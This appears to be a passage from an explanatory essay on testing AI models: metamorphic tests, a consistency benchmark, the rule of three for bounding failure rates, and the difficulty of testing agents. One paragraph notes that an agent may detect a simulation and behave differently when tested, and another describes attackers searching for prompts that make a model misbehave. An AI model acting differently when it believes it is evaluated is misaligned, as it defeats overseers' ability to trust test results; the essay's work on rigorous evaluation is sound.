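A checker can use similar relations to test an AI model. If two loan applications differ only in the applicant's name, the model should make the same decision on both. If someone adds a serious symptom to a medical question, the advice should not become less urgent. These tests need no answer key, and they can find unfair or careless behaviour that a comparison with a trusted copy would miss. But a model can pass them and still behave badly, since rejecting every loan passes the first test and always recommending an ambulance passes the second.

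The relation also has to be true. Changing "my father" to "my four-year-old son" in a question about painkillers should change the dose, so a test that expects the same answer would be wrong. A compiler tester can use the programming language's rules to tell which edits are harmless, while an AI tester often has to rely on common sense.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer easy questions. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each prompt has a known answer, so this isn't strictly metamorphic testing, but it does check whether success carries over to closely related questions.

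The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and for every family of related prompts they got at least one of four tries right. On a stricter score for consistency across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

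Much of the drop among the best models comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each of four independent tries, it will get all four right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The fall to 86% is therefore weak evidence that changes in wording confuse these models.

The lower figure still matters because people who depend on a model use it repeatedly. At that rate, a warehouse that uses a model to count the items in four photographs a day would get at least one wrong count roughly every week.

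Kelly and colleagues chose exam questions that are easy for people and that some model had already answered wrongly, so the exam isn't a sample of ordinary use. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text might do better.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system passes every one of n trials. If it fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, set the chance at 5%:

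(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%.

If a model had passed all 596 of OpenAI's prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as one in 200. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. Even then, a service that answers a billion requests a day could give 1,000 bad answers daily.

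A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the repaired model is a new system, and the old trials count as evidence about it only if there is good reason to think the repair changed nothing else.

The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, three million passes support a limit of one in 500,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester could reword each of 1,000 questions 3,000 times. If the model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to three million.

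The trials also have to resemble the requests the system will receive in use. Guo and Wolfe's prompts are mostly simple, everyday ones and include no attempts to trick the model. An attacker who spends a week looking for a prompt that makes the model misbehave may find one that ordinary users would type once in a billion requests, and can then send it every day. The rule of three doesn't bound this risk, however many ordinary trials the tester runs.

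### Agents in changing surroundings

It is especially hard to run trials that resemble real use when the system is an agent. An agent that orders parts for a factory might read emails, compare prices on suppliers' websites and update a database. If it was tested in March, the trials used that month's prices, suppliers and software. By June, one supplier may have redesigned its website and another may have started negotiating through its own agent. The model's weights haven't changed, but it now faces situations that were not in the trials.

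The agent also changes its own surroundings. If it orders the wrong part at step 10, it takes every later step in a situation created by that mistake. Two trials can begin identically and be completely different by step 50, so testing each kind of step separately doesn't cover the combinations of steps.

Small risks add up over a long task. If each step goes seriously wrong one time in 1,000, a task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one serious error. To set a limit on the failure rate per task, a tester must therefore count whole tasks, which take much longer than single answers. Three million tasks of one hour each would take 342 years on one system. On 1,000 systems running at once they would take about four months, and the developer may well have released a new version by then.

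Testing an agent in a simulation is faster and safer, but the agent may notice the simulation and behave differently, as it may in any test. OpenAI's new Spec instructs the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the instruction mentions only side effects and not all effects. Testers can't assume that the model follows the instruction, because that is one of the things they have to test.

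A company can get stronger evidence from its trials by restricting the agent. If the factory's agent may buy only from ten approved suppliers, through a fixed ordering form and with a spending limit, its trials can cover a much larger share of the situations it will meet. ASTM's aircraft standard similarly limits a system to situations that its monitors and recovery functions can handle. The restriction makes the agent less useful, since it can't buy from an eleventh supplier that offers a better price.

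The company can also keep counting failures after release. Real tasks are more representative than any simulation, and a busy service collects them quickly. But these failures affect customers, so the company must rule out the worst ones before release.
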